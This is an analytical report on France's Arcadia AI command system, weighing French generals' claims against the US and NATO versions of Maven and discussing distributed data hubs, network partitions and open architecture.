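# Arcadia, France's Sovereign AI Combat Data System

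## What the French general announced

Arcadia is an AI-supported command system that the French armed forces are developing. It is meant to help headquarters officers make sense of incoming data so that commanders can decide faster. French officials present it as France's answer to Maven, the American software that NATO began using in 2025 to help commanders find targets and make decisions. They want a national system so that French command does not depend on a foreign company or government.

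The Armed Forces Ministry has disclosed little about how Arcadia works internally. Most public information comes from briefings that a few officers gave reporters from April 2026 onward. The speaker at the April briefing did not use the name Arcadia.

### The briefing at Montmorillon

Gen. Benoît Desmeulles commands the 1st Army Corps, the headquarters that would lead French and allied divisions in a major land war. On 11 April 2026, during Orion 26, a large military exercise, he spoke to three reporters at the Montmorillon camp in western France. Ruitenberg, who covers Europe for the trade newspaper Defense News, published the general's remarks on AI on 16 April.

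Desmeulles said the armed forces were working with partners on "a sovereign system that will essentially be the equivalent of Maven". It would use advanced AI, have data at its centre and provide a "true distributed working capability". He did not explain that phrase, which presumably means that staff in several places can work on the same data at the same time.

The timetable is the least certain part of the statement. According to Ruitenberg, the general said that the system could be ready in a matter of months and that exercises could include it in September 2027, though that was seventeen months away. Desmeulles may have meant an early version for his own staff in 2026 and a more robust one for exercises a year later, but he declined to give specifics. Both dates are the reporter's paraphrase, not direct quotes. A companion article from the same briefing, Defense News' *France puts mobile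 corps command to the test in major war scenario* (2026), has the firmer wording that France "in coming months will add" the capability. The two articles don't show whether Desmeulles said "could" or "will".

He also said that his corps was already getting "very, very good" results, though there was still a little way to go. He was describing the corps' habit of putting data at the centre of its work, not a test of the new system.

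Desmeulles did not name the system or the partners. Ruitenberg ended his article with a paragraph on French industry, which mentioned Comand AI, ChapsVision and the AI business of the engine maker Safran as AI companies active in defence, and Mistral AI as a major developer of large language models (AI models that learn from large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and draft). Later summaries described these four firms as the system's developers, but nothing in the article supports that. When another general listed the companies involved in June, he named two of the four, Mistral AI and Safran's AI business, along with Thales and Airbus. In October, six months after the briefing, La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) described ChapsVision and the software firm Systematic as still competing with Thales for Arcadia contracts.

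### What a corps headquarters does, and why it drowns in data

In military usage, "command and control", or C2, means the people, procedures and technology a commander relies on to understand a situation, give orders and follow their execution. The defence electronics group Thales (2026) quotes NATO's definition as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated individual" over the forces assigned to a mission. French doctrine differs slightly in treating control as a part of command. Command is one officer's responsibility and runs from analysing the situation to issuing orders and judging the results, while control covers directing the execution and evaluating its results. Under both definitions, the authority belongs to a person. Software such as Arcadia is part of the supporting equipment, which Thales' *L'IA pour les centres de commandements & contrôle* (2026) describes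 as an information system connected to sensors (cameras, radars, weather stations) and to weapons.

An army corps is a formation of several divisions. In this phase of Orion 26, Desmeulles's corps had five divisions, with some 120,000 simulated troops, under French, Polish, British, Italian and Spanish divisional headquarters. Only the headquarters took part, and software from the French firm Masa Group simulated the fighting.

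A command post is the staff and equipment used to command a unit in the field. The 1st Army Corps has spread its own over three sites, according to Defense News. The forward post, CP1, sits 80 to 100 kilometres from the fighting, in six armoured vehicles full of computers and radios. About 50 people work there, where an older command post would have had 500. A second post farther back handles logistics and support from the host nation. The third is a seventeenth-century citadel in Lille, in northern France, which houses about 90% of the command staff and the main data infrastructure. Satellite, radio and mobile networks connect the three.

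This arrangement is meant to help the headquarters survive, because a large, immobile one is a target. Even the small one is hard to hide. Three lieutenants who played the enemy found CP1 fairly easily on the Thursday by tracking its electromagnetic emissions and then flying a small drone over it. Two days later, a decoy post with fake emissions slowed them down.

A corps commander sees almost nothing of the battle himself. He depends on overlapping reports from the divisions and from drones, radars and other sensors. If a drone, a radar and a patrol each detect the same enemy vehicle, three reports arrive with slightly different positions and times. Somebody has to work out that they describe one vehicle, place it on the map, pass its position to whoever needs it and notice when it moves. With five divisions in contact with an enemy, this happens all day and in every arm at once.

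*IA de défense* (2026), from the financial news site Boursorama, puts the data load of a future war at millions of items a minute. That figure is loose and refers to war in general rather than to one headquarters. But even a thousand items a minute, divided among the 50 people at CP1, would leave each person three seconds per item if they did nothing else. Moving the reading to Lille helps only as long as the links to Lille work.

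The French military wants AI to address this problem, which it had identified before Arcadia. The armed forces' centre for concepts and doctrine (CICDE) wrote in *Commandement et contrôle interarmées en environnement multimilieux-multichamps* (2022) that superiority in decision-making would depend by 2030–2040 on the ability to master data. Desmeulles called data the ammunition of the command post. Two days before Desmeulles's briefing, the head of the Army, Gen. Pierre Schill, told deputies that the first task was to decide faster than the adversary, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 51* (2026). He also listed the use of AI among the means that new defence spending would strengthen.

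### Was he talking about Arcadia?

The name comes from another officer, Gen. Patrick Justel, then second in command of the Army staff, who told reporters on 4 June 2026 that Arcadia "is our response to Maven". According to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, Justel said that the French had been developing it with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, and that the Army had already tried it in two exercises. These were Dacian Fall, in Romania, and Orion 26, during which Desmeulles had given his briefing.

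The two descriptions match closely. Each general spoke of an AI-supported command system for the French armed forces, compared it with Maven and justified it on grounds of sovereignty. *NATO drills* (Rommen, 2026) describes Arcadia as linking command posts to servers in the field instead of a distant centre, which also fits Desmeulles's word "distributed".

Official statements since then make a second candidate unlikely. A press note from the Ministère des Armées (2026), dated 8 July, describes Arcadia as France's own AI-based command and control system. On 29 September the armed forces presented it to journalists as their future command software. Lausson (2026), in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*, again described it as the reply to Maven and said it would not enter service before the end of 2027. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European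 rival* reports that the two countries have since named Arcadia in a joint declaration as a starting point for a European alternative. If the ministry were building another sovereign Maven on the same schedule, it would probably have mentioned it on at least one of these occasions.

Desmeulles spoke in the future tense about a system that, according to Justel, the Army tried out in the same exercise. This is probably less of a contradiction than it looks, since Orion 26 continued after 11 April with a live phase involving 12,500 troops, and he could still call a prototype on trial a future system. Desmeulles may instead have meant Artemis, an earlier ministry project that uses AI to process large amounts of defence data. Schill named Artemis IA, along with the robotics project Pendragon, when he told deputies which programmes would receive growing resources. But Justel said that Arcadia builds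 on Artemis, so even then Desmeulles and Justel would have been describing an older and a newer stage of the same work.

The identification is therefore very likely right, though it is an inference from matching descriptions. If it is wrong, Arcadia would still be France's declared answer to Maven, because Justel and the ministry have said so. Only Desmeulles's two dates and the word "equivalent", which is stronger than Justel's "response", would no longer apply to Arcadia.

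### Who is responsible for it in Paris

Arcadia involves more than the Army, although both generals came from it. Justel said that the Army, the general staff and the Defence Digital Commissariat had all been working on alternatives to Maven.

The general staff (état-major des armées) stands above the Army, Navy and Air and Space Force. Its head, the chief of the defence staff, directs the forces in operations and shares responsibility for their equipment. Arcadia seems ultimately to belong to the general staff, since La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) calls it the staff's future command platform. In July, the ministry also put forward a naval officer, Rear Adm. Vincent Sébastien, head of its digital strategy division, to report on Arcadia's trial at a NATO exercise.

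The Army staff prepares the land forces for war, which covers their equipment, organisation and training. The Army has promised a deployable division in 2027 and a full corps in 2030, which partly explains the hurry. According to Justel, the Army has been working out, partly by itself and partly with the companies, which staff tasks Arcadia should take on. AASSDN's *Arrivée du général Patrick Justel à la tête de la DRM* records that he became director of military intelligence on 26 July 2026, so he no longer speaks for the Army staff.

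The Defence Digital Commissariat is the ministry's service for networks and digital systems. Defense News calls it the "Defense Digital Commission". Its exact role in Arcadia is unclear beyond Justel's remark.

Justel's list also left out two other bodies that might be expected on it. One is AMIAD, the ministry's artificial intelligence agency, created in May 2024. It coordinates defence AI projects, designs AI for the forces and assesses what companies offer, and it aimed to have 300 staff by the end of 2026, according to AASSDN's *AMIAD une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*. It also has a supercomputer, ASGARD, on which it can train models with the ministry's classified data, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin* (2026). Few commercial developers could do that. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with the agency's deputy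 technical director, puts Arcadia first among the military's AI projects in its introduction, which suggests that AMIAD is involved but doesn't show how much.

The other is the DGA, the defence procurement agency. It equips the forces and supports the French arms industry, and its head runs the main equipment budget jointly with the chief of the defence staff, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*. An enthusiastic staff and some willing companies can get a system through a few exercises, but equipping a whole army with it requires contracts and a budget line, which normally go through the DGA.

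### The claims to test

Between them, the two generals made six claims about the system. Some are more precise than others, and some concern only part of it.

1. It will be the equivalent of Maven. This is Desmeulles's claim, with "essentially" in front of it.
2. It is distributed and open. Both generals described the first quality. Justel added the second, by which he meant that any manufacturer can plug in and none owns the data.
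3. It is sovereign. Both generals said so or implied it, and neither gave a definition.
4. It can work with allied systems. Justel said that its designers follow Federated Mission Networking, NATO's framework of standards for connecting national command systems.
5. It leaves decisions to commanders. Justel said this about Berthier, the Army's language model for staff officers, rather than about Arcadia as a whole.
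6. It will be available soon, which in April 2026 meant either a few months or September 2027.

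## Maven, and what would count as an equivalent

Desmeulles promised an equivalent of Maven without saying which Maven he meant. The name covers a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the analysis of drone video, a software platform that US forces now use to find and strike targets, and the version of that platform that NATO bought in 2025. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven*, took him to mean the Pentagon's programme. But Desmeulles was leading allied headquarters in an exercise at the time, and such a coalition is most likely to share NATO's version. Which one he meant affects how much he promised, because NATO's version, according to Justel, does not perform like the American one.

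### Project Maven

In 2017 the US deputy defense secretary, Bob Work, set up Project Maven, a team to bring AI into military operations, and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, in charge. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the scale with a 2022 estimate from the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

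Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI firms that took part in Maven. Another contractor, ECS Federal, brought firms in and dropped them as the work required. Palantir was one of these suppliers before it became joint lead contractor, responsible for the screens and the workflow software.

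Project Maven still exists and is broader than Palantir's platform. It also produces the AI models that recognise military objects in images, and the platform takes in their detections along with many other data streams. A country could therefore copy the platform and still lack good recognition models, or have good models but no comparable platform.

### The Maven Smart System

The platform took shape at the 18th Airborne Corps, an American headquarters for rapid deployments. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and the corps wanted faster artillery. Their exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters, according to the Department of War. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, each timed to an exercise that tested the new software, and Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers to collect complaints.

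In May 2024, a five-year contract extended the software to thousands of users at five of the Pentagon's combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). The contract was worth $480 million, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised its ceiling to almost $1.3 billion through 2029, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Palantir announced another contract, worth up to $99.8 million over five years, that opened the software to every military service. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, but that also covers another battle-management system, the Joint Fires Network.

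The number of Maven users has grown quickly. CSIS put it at more than 20,000 in May 2025. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. These totals don't show how often each person uses the software. In October the Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It has also spread to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

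Despite this growth, Maven only recently gained the prospect of a permanent place in the budget. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. His reason, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), was "stable funding". Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered.

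Palantir supplied the platform's language model, Anthropic's Claude, which was the first leading model available on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic then refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked that designation in August 2026. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have meanwhile agreed to provide their models on classified networks.

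### The version NATO bought

NATO's communications agency (NCIA) finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. DefenseScoop quotes NATO as saying the acquisition took only six months from the statement of requirements. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

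The system reached what NATO calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's security board has cleared it for the classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The agency confirmed the milestone in a letter dated 26 June to SHAPE's vice chief of staff, a French general. The NATO exercise in Poland where France was due to try out Arcadia ended the same day.

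Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, says that Maven reached only "initial" capability this year. That may be a mistake, but the word "technical" in NATO's own phrase could distinguish delivering the software from getting people to work with it. AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users, and everyone in Allied Command Operations can now use the system. Yet Col. Arnel David, the US Army officer directing NATO's Maven team, told Forces News that officers of his rank still prefer to "stick with the PowerPoint".

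### From a camera to a strike

Suppose a drone films an enemy rocket launcher at the edge of a wood. The video enters Maven along with everything else the headquarters receives, including radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly units. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The software puts all this information on a single map. Analysts used to collect it from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places, which Cukor estimates took 97% of their time.

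A computer-vision model, an AI trained to recognise things in images, then picks out the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the screen. The box is only a guess at this stage, and an analyst confirms or corrects its label. Users can choose which algorithms to run, and Probasco reports that soldiers switched some off when they saw accuracy fall.

If the launcher looks worth attacking, an operator selects it as a candidate target. The staff must establish what it is, exactly where it is, whether they may lawfully strike it, and how urgent it is compared with other targets. Maven routes the request through the chain of command for approval.

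Maven then lists and ranks the aircraft or launchers within reach to help the operator choose a weapon. The operator can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, and send the order from the same screen. According to the Department of War, an American rocket-launcher unit in a December 2025 exercise received targeting data through Maven while practising loading its vehicle onto a transport aircraft.

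After the strike, the operator watches the launcher through whatever sensors still cover it, and analysts store their damage assessment in the system.

Alongside this chain, officers can use large language models to question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections or ask for possible courses of action. The evidence for these functions is weaker. CSIS relied partly on a former official's description and on Palantir's demonstrations. One demonstration, from 2023, showed planned features in an invented scenario.

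### How much faster, and with how many fewer people?

The best-known comparison about Maven is that the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. According to Probasco, who reports the comparison, many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They were studying how the Army built the software, so they didn't run a trial in which people worked through the same targets with and without Maven. The study doesn't specify whether "match" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was attacking practice targets in exercises, and sensors and networks had improved in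 the twenty years between. The two headcounts also may not cover the same jobs, because some work that the 2,000 did by hand may now fall to people outside the cell, such as those who build and maintain the recognition models.

The comparison is decent evidence that a small cell with modern tools can run a fast targeting process in an exercise, but it doesn't show how much of the hundredfold difference is due to Maven.

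Claims about speed have similar gaps. In August 2024 C4ISRNet quoted an officer of the corps, Cogbill, as saying that passing a target now took less than a minute. He was describing a single handover, so his figure leaves out most of the chain. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* makes clear that the often-repeated figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal. At that rate, a cell of 20 people working separately would have 72 seconds for each decision, including decisions to leave something alone.

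An anonymous official at the US agency for satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim, but there is no explanation of how these gains were measured. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, but that total also depends on the supply of aircraft and bombs.

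None of these figures measures accuracy. A targeting cell that works ten times faster but mislabels twice as many vehicles may be worse than the old one. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. Error rates may well exist, since the contractor MORSE Corporation tested the algorithms continuously during development, but Probasco reports no results from those tests.

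NATO has published even less about its own version. It says it tested the system extensively in exercises over the past year, but the only concrete result in its announcement comes from Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where Maven automated the scripting of the exercise and the responses of the opposing side. This does not show how well a staff commands with Maven.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Arcadia could be Maven's equivalent in function, performance or role. It is equivalent in function if a staff can do the same tasks with it, and in performance if the staff can do those tasks as quickly and accurately, and with as much data. It is equivalent in role if a headquarters depends on it for the same part of its work, even if its tools differ from Maven's. A system can meet one of these standards but not another.

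Functions are the easiest to compare. According to CSIS, Palantir's documentation lists six baseline capabilities for Maven: managing the picture of the battle, managing targets, planning and carrying out operations, detecting objects with computer vision, deciding what to disclose to allies, and generative AI. The table breaks these into narrower functions and compares them with what Desmeulles and Justel said in their briefings. "Not described" means neither general mentioned the function, and "Unknown" means neither did but there is some indirect sign of it.

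| Function | In Maven | The generals on Arcadia | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine data from many sources | One map shows sensor feeds and friendly forces | Command posts share data through servers in the field | Described, though without mention of a single map |
| Detect objects in images | AI models label objects and analysts check them | Nothing | Unknown |
| Manage targets | Staff select, approve and track targets | Nothing | Unknown |
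| Match a weapon to a target and send the order | Software ranks the options and an operator sends the order | Nothing | Not described |
| Assess the damage | Analysts watch the result and record it | Nothing | Not described |
| Summarise and search information | Language-model assistants | Berthier summarises information and retrieves operational data | Described for Berthier |
| Help draft plans | Language models suggest courses of action | Berthier helps staff draft proposed courses of action | Described for Berthier |
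| Share information with allies | Software tracks disclosure rules and sends out what staff may release | The design follows NATO's networking standards | Partly described |
| Limit access by role and clearance | Each user sees only permitted data | Nothing | Not described |
| Connect other firms' software | Outside tools feed data into Maven | Any manufacturer can plug in | Described |

The evidence behind both "unknown" entries is weak. Safran.AI, one of the firms Justel named, specialises in analysing imagery, so object detection would be an obvious job for it. For target management, the only source is Aliyeva's article for the Azerbaijani outlet AzerNEWS. *France is testing non-US AI for military planning* says that Arcadia supports targeting decisions but doesn't attribute this to any official. The entries for Berthier also need caution, because Justel presented it as part of the Army's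 work on AI for command, which leaves open whether it runs inside Arcadia.

Almost all the gaps concern the chain from a detected object to a strike, which is what made Maven famous. The generals described shared data, summaries, drafting and openness to other firms, but not that chain. Their silence is weak evidence that Arcadia lacks it, because an army has good reasons not to discuss how it selects targets, and Justel was speaking at a press briefing, not presenting a specification. Still, the Pentagon has demonstrated its own chain in public. Until French officials describe something comparable, there is no public basis for calling Arcadia functionally equivalent to Maven.

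NATO's version also supports targeting, so it would not be an easier standard in this respect. Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, who heads AI in the alliance's Maven team, told AFCEA that he can tag an image so that it never appears in "our targeting workflows". If a nation shares a commercial satellite picture on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, the software enforces that condition.

### Does NATO's Maven perform worse than the American one?

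Performance is harder to judge, partly because Justel said in June that NATO's Maven has different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance". The remark appears in the full text of Ruitenberg's report, which UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, reposted as *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*.

Justel is right about the databases. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, quotes Col. David as saying that the alliance's version holds NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres. The functions also differ, at least in part. NATO personnel had built and deployed more than 50 applications of their own by mid-2026, and the system supports language models from France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta, while the US version has relied on Claude. These differences do not necessarily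 make NATO's version inferior. AFCEA reported that David told a Brussels audience in June that NATO had "the most advanced platform now within the alliance" for controlling who may see which data.

Justel offered no performance figures. NATO and Palantir both answered Ruitenberg's questions for the same article, but their published replies concern whether Maven works with other systems. NATO later said the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, but it could have asked for less than the Americans have. Lubecke speaks of Maven's "combat-proven track record", but that record comes from American combat operations. Justel's claim is plausible, if only because US forces have been developing their version for years longer and with far more users. He also had an interest in making it, since he was presenting a rival product, and without a side-by-side test it remains his opinion.

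A claim about Arcadia's performance would face the same difficulty. Supporting it would require a staff to do the same task with each system, with a time limit and a count of errors. Even a good result would not last without maintenance. When changing weather made one of Maven's algorithms less accurate, the soldiers took the problem to the developers, who adjusted the algorithm. France would need a similar arrangement for as long as it used Arcadia.

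### The place in the headquarters

Desmeulles probably meant an equivalent in role, since the qualities he named describe a place in the headquarters more than a set of tools. Thales' *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle* (2026) offers a usable standard by dividing command and control into making decisions (including planning and directing operations), passing on orders, reports and intelligence, and running the networks and equipment behind both. A system with Maven's role would support all three every day. Justel's plan to connect every command post to Arcadia is aimed at that role.

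Software acquires such a role only when a staff comes to depend on it. Janes reported that during the NATO rollout, when Maven was already running at SHAPE, Vice Adm. Morley said the alliance was at the "foothills" of understanding what the software could do. One practical sign of dependence is that people stop using other systems. Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military once used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Neither French general said which existing software Arcadia would replace.

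## A distributed and open system: where the data sits and who can connect

Both generals described Arcadia as distributed, but they meant different things. The "true distributed working capability" that Ruitenberg quoted from Desmeulles lets officers in several places work on the same data. Justel was describing where the data is stored. A system can have either quality without the other. Colleagues who edit a shared document on one company's server have distributed work and central storage. If an army gives each headquarters its own database, its storage is distributed, but its officers may not be working together. The generals want Arcadia to have both qualities, which conflict as soon as a link fails.

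### Servers in the field

Justel called the design "highly decentralized", according to the June report, which UNDEF reposted in full. Every command post would connect to servers in the field instead of a distant central cloud. Each of these servers, or data hubs, stores and processes data for the command posts near it. The hubs connect directly to one another in a mesh network, so a message can take another route when a hub on its path stops responding.

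A corps with five divisions illustrates the difference. If the divisions connect only through the corps, there are five links, and losing the corps server isolates all five divisions. If all six have a hub and every hub connects to every other, there are 15 links, and losing any one hub leaves 10 links connecting the other five. A real mesh would have fewer links because hills and limited radio range would rule some out.

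Justel said the design was chosen because it spreads the data, so that a strike or a lost connection leaves "the autonomy of what remains" intact, and because it is "easier to implement".

The survival argument is sound as long as hubs and links fail one at a time, but a jammer that covers a whole valley may cut every radio link in it at once. Radio emissions also reveal positions. They led the mock enemy to the corps' forward command post during Orion 26, and hubs that keep exchanging copies by radio would add to them. A headquarters therefore needs a fallback for when its software fails. In *Comment conquérir un état-major sans jamais déclarer la guerre*, San Nicolas, a French colonel who works on digital strategy, asks staffs whether they could plan a complex manoeuvre on a paper map in under thirty minutes. The question applies to Arcadia as much as to any American product.

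Justel's second reason, that a distributed system is easier to implement, is probably right while only a few hubs are connected. The Army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more, so it can connect them a few at a time without first building a large central cloud. The argument is less clearly right for dozens of hubs, because each one needs power, repairs, protection and someone who understands it. The AI models on the hubs also need regular updates. Thales wants command systems to include a workshop where staff can retrain, check and install models, either in France or in the theatre of operations. If an update reaches only some of the hubs, two command posts could label the same vehicle differently because one is running an older model.

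He did not say how many hubs the Army has. In April, Desmeulles's corps still kept its main data infrastructure in the citadel at Lille, which is closer to the arrangement Justel wants to move away from than to the one he described.

### Is Maven really centralised?

Justel drew the contrast with Maven, and Euronews (2026) repeated it without testing it. Part of the contrast fits what NATO has said, since the alliance's version of Maven keeps its data in NATO data centres. A unit in the field reaches these centres over long links, and when the links go down, the unit loses access to any data it has not already copied.

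But several data centres can hold copies of the same data, so losing one need not stop the system. The software can also run outside a data centre. Thales says command software in general runs on anything from a data centre to a computer aboard an armoured vehicle. Palantir sells a tool called Apollo that installs and updates its programs on separate machines, including ones that are offline much of the time. Putting a Maven server in the field therefore depends mostly on money, security rules and effort.

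So Justel's remark may fairly describe how NATO runs Maven at its higher headquarters, but it is weak evidence of a limit in the product. Settling the matter would require a trial, cutting one command post's links under each system and then counting the tasks its staff can still finish after an hour and after a day.

### When the network splits

Local servers keep a cut-off command post working, but its data can then diverge from the data at other posts. The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, describes this trade-off. Under the theorem, no distributed system can guarantee all three of these properties: consistency (anyone who reads an item gets its latest version), availability (every working server answers every request) and partition tolerance (the system keeps its guarantees when the network loses messages between its parts).

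Two servers, A and B, are enough to show the idea behind the proof. If the link between them is cut and an item then changes on A, a user who requests that item from B will either get an outdated answer or have to wait until the link returns, which means B is unavailable. Better software can't avoid this, because B has received nothing to show that the item changed.

Links will fail on a battlefield, so the designer must choose between the other two guarantees. Each part of the network can stop accepting changes until the link returns, or it can carry on and risk holding a different picture from the rest. Justel's autonomy requires carrying on, which puts at risk the common picture that Desmeulles's shared work depends on.

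In an invented example, a tank company is guarding a bridge when the link between the forward and rear command posts fails at 10:00. At 10:05 the rear post orders the company to hold the bridge until dark. At 10:07 the forward post, which has just seen the enemy crossing farther north, orders it to leave the bridge and block the northern road. The company can hear only the forward post, so it goes north. When the link returns at 11:00, the two posts' hubs hold contradictory orders for the same company.

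The simplest fix is to keep the newer order, but this works here only if the clocks agree. If the forward post's clock runs three minutes slow, its order is stamped 10:04, and the software discards the order that the company is carrying out. Keeping both orders and alerting an officer is safer, but it takes up the officer's attention, and there may be hundreds of such alerts after a long cut.

Neither repair helps between 10:07 and 11:00, when the rear post's map showed the company at the bridge and no friendly troops on the northern road. If the rear post's artillery had noticed vehicles on that road at 10:40, it might have fired on its own side.

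Preventing the conflict is better, for instance by letting only one post at a time give the company orders while the other sends requests. But if the post in charge goes quiet, the other can't tell whether it has been destroyed or jammed. The second post could then take over too late, leaving the company without a commander in the meantime, or too soon, leaving it with two. Armies have long dealt with this by naming a successor in advance, and the software would need to follow the same rule.

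Another method is to let only a majority of the hubs accept changes. If there are five hubs, a group of at least three can still make changes, while any smaller group can only read the data. Two groups cannot both contain three of the five, so they cannot issue conflicting orders. The drawback is that the smaller group, which cannot make changes, may well be the division doing the fighting.

A sensible design would probably handle sightings differently from orders, target approvals and ammunition. Sightings are fairly easy to reconcile, since two hubs can collect them separately and combine the lists later. Some duplicates will remain, and Thales says that operators must be able to merge two tracks into one or split one into two by hand. Orders, target approvals and ammunition are much harder to reconcile. If two posts each assign the last ten rockets, combining their lists later cannot make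 up the shortfall.

France has not disclosed which of these methods Arcadia uses, or whether Arcadia treats orders differently from sightings. Justel's phrase about autonomy shows only that he wants hubs to keep working when they are cut off from the others.

### Why video has to stay where it arrives

A working link has limits too. Suppose that two hubs share a radio link of 1 megabit per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so in an hour the link can carry

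1,000,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 450,000,000 bytes, or 450 MB.

A drone video of 5 megabits per second produces 2.25 GB in the same hour. Sending it would occupy the whole link for five hours, leaving no capacity for orders. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of French equipment. A good satellite or mobile connection can be many times faster, but a headquarters also watches many drones.

Text needs much less bandwidth than video. If a report of a detected vehicle, with its type, position and time, takes 500 bytes, the same link can carry 250 reports a second. The hub that receives the video should therefore run the recognition model and forward only the results, perhaps with a few still images so that an analyst elsewhere can check them.

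Thales describes an intermediate solution. An AI model at the sending end divides an image into regions such as cars, people and buildings, keeps detail in the regions that matter and compresses the rest heavily. In Thales's example, which ran on a small mobile computer, replacing the picture with a simple map of its regions cut the data by a factor of 100. If the same saving held for video, 20 drone feeds would fit on the 1-megabit link. But the map loses detail, so an analyst who receives a coloured patch marked "vehicle" can't tell whether it is a tank or an inflatable decoy.

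This qualifies Justel's first reason. Positions, orders and reports are small enough to copy to every hub, so they can survive the loss of any one hub. Most raw video is too large for that. If a missile destroys the hub that stores the video, the other hubs still have the model's detections, but nobody can check them against the footage.

### Copies that an enemy can capture

Each extra copy of the data can also be stolen. The risk is greater at a hub near the front, which the enemy could capture with its disks intact, than in a guarded building in Lille.

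The usual answer is data-centric security, which protects each item of data individually instead of relying on defences around the network. An intelligence report, for example, carries a label for its classification and the nationalities that may read it, and it stays encrypted for everyone else. Thales recommends this approach for exchanges between command systems, with access rules based on attributes such as an officer's role. A naval strategy in Cols Bleus (2025), the French Navy's magazine, calls for a security "grammar" carried by the data. France and Germany also agreed to examine data-centric security together, among other subjects, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir*.

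A split network also makes this harder. Headquarters may withdraw an officer's access, or learn that the enemy has captured a hub and tell the others to stop trusting it. A hub that is cut off at that moment will not get the message and will keep applying the old permissions. It could refuse access to anything sensitive until it can check for changes, but then its staff would lose the autonomy the design was meant to give them. France has not disclosed who holds the encryption keys for Arcadia's hubs, how a captured hub loses its access or how much data each hub stores.

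### What an open architecture is

Justel also promised that "any manufacturer can plug in". He contrasted this with a way of buying "that we've known for years", in which the forces hand a system to a manufacturer and then "everything is closed, they own all the data". He was criticising past dealings with industry in general, not only with Palantir.

An open architecture divides a system into parts that connect through interfaces. Firms that want to connect to the system receive the interface specifications, which set out the exact form in which one part passes data or requests to another. A company with a better drone detector can then replace the old one without permission from whoever built the map. The code inside each part can stay secret.

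Open source refers to the code, which anyone may read, change and share under the terms of its licence. A system can have an open architecture without containing any open-source code, and an open-source program can be hard to connect to if its interfaces change every month.

Exchanging files falls well short of either. Suppose the detector produces a spreadsheet every ten minutes and a sergeant loads it onto the map. The two systems share data, but the map may be ten minutes late, and an analyst's corrections to its labels never get back to the detector.

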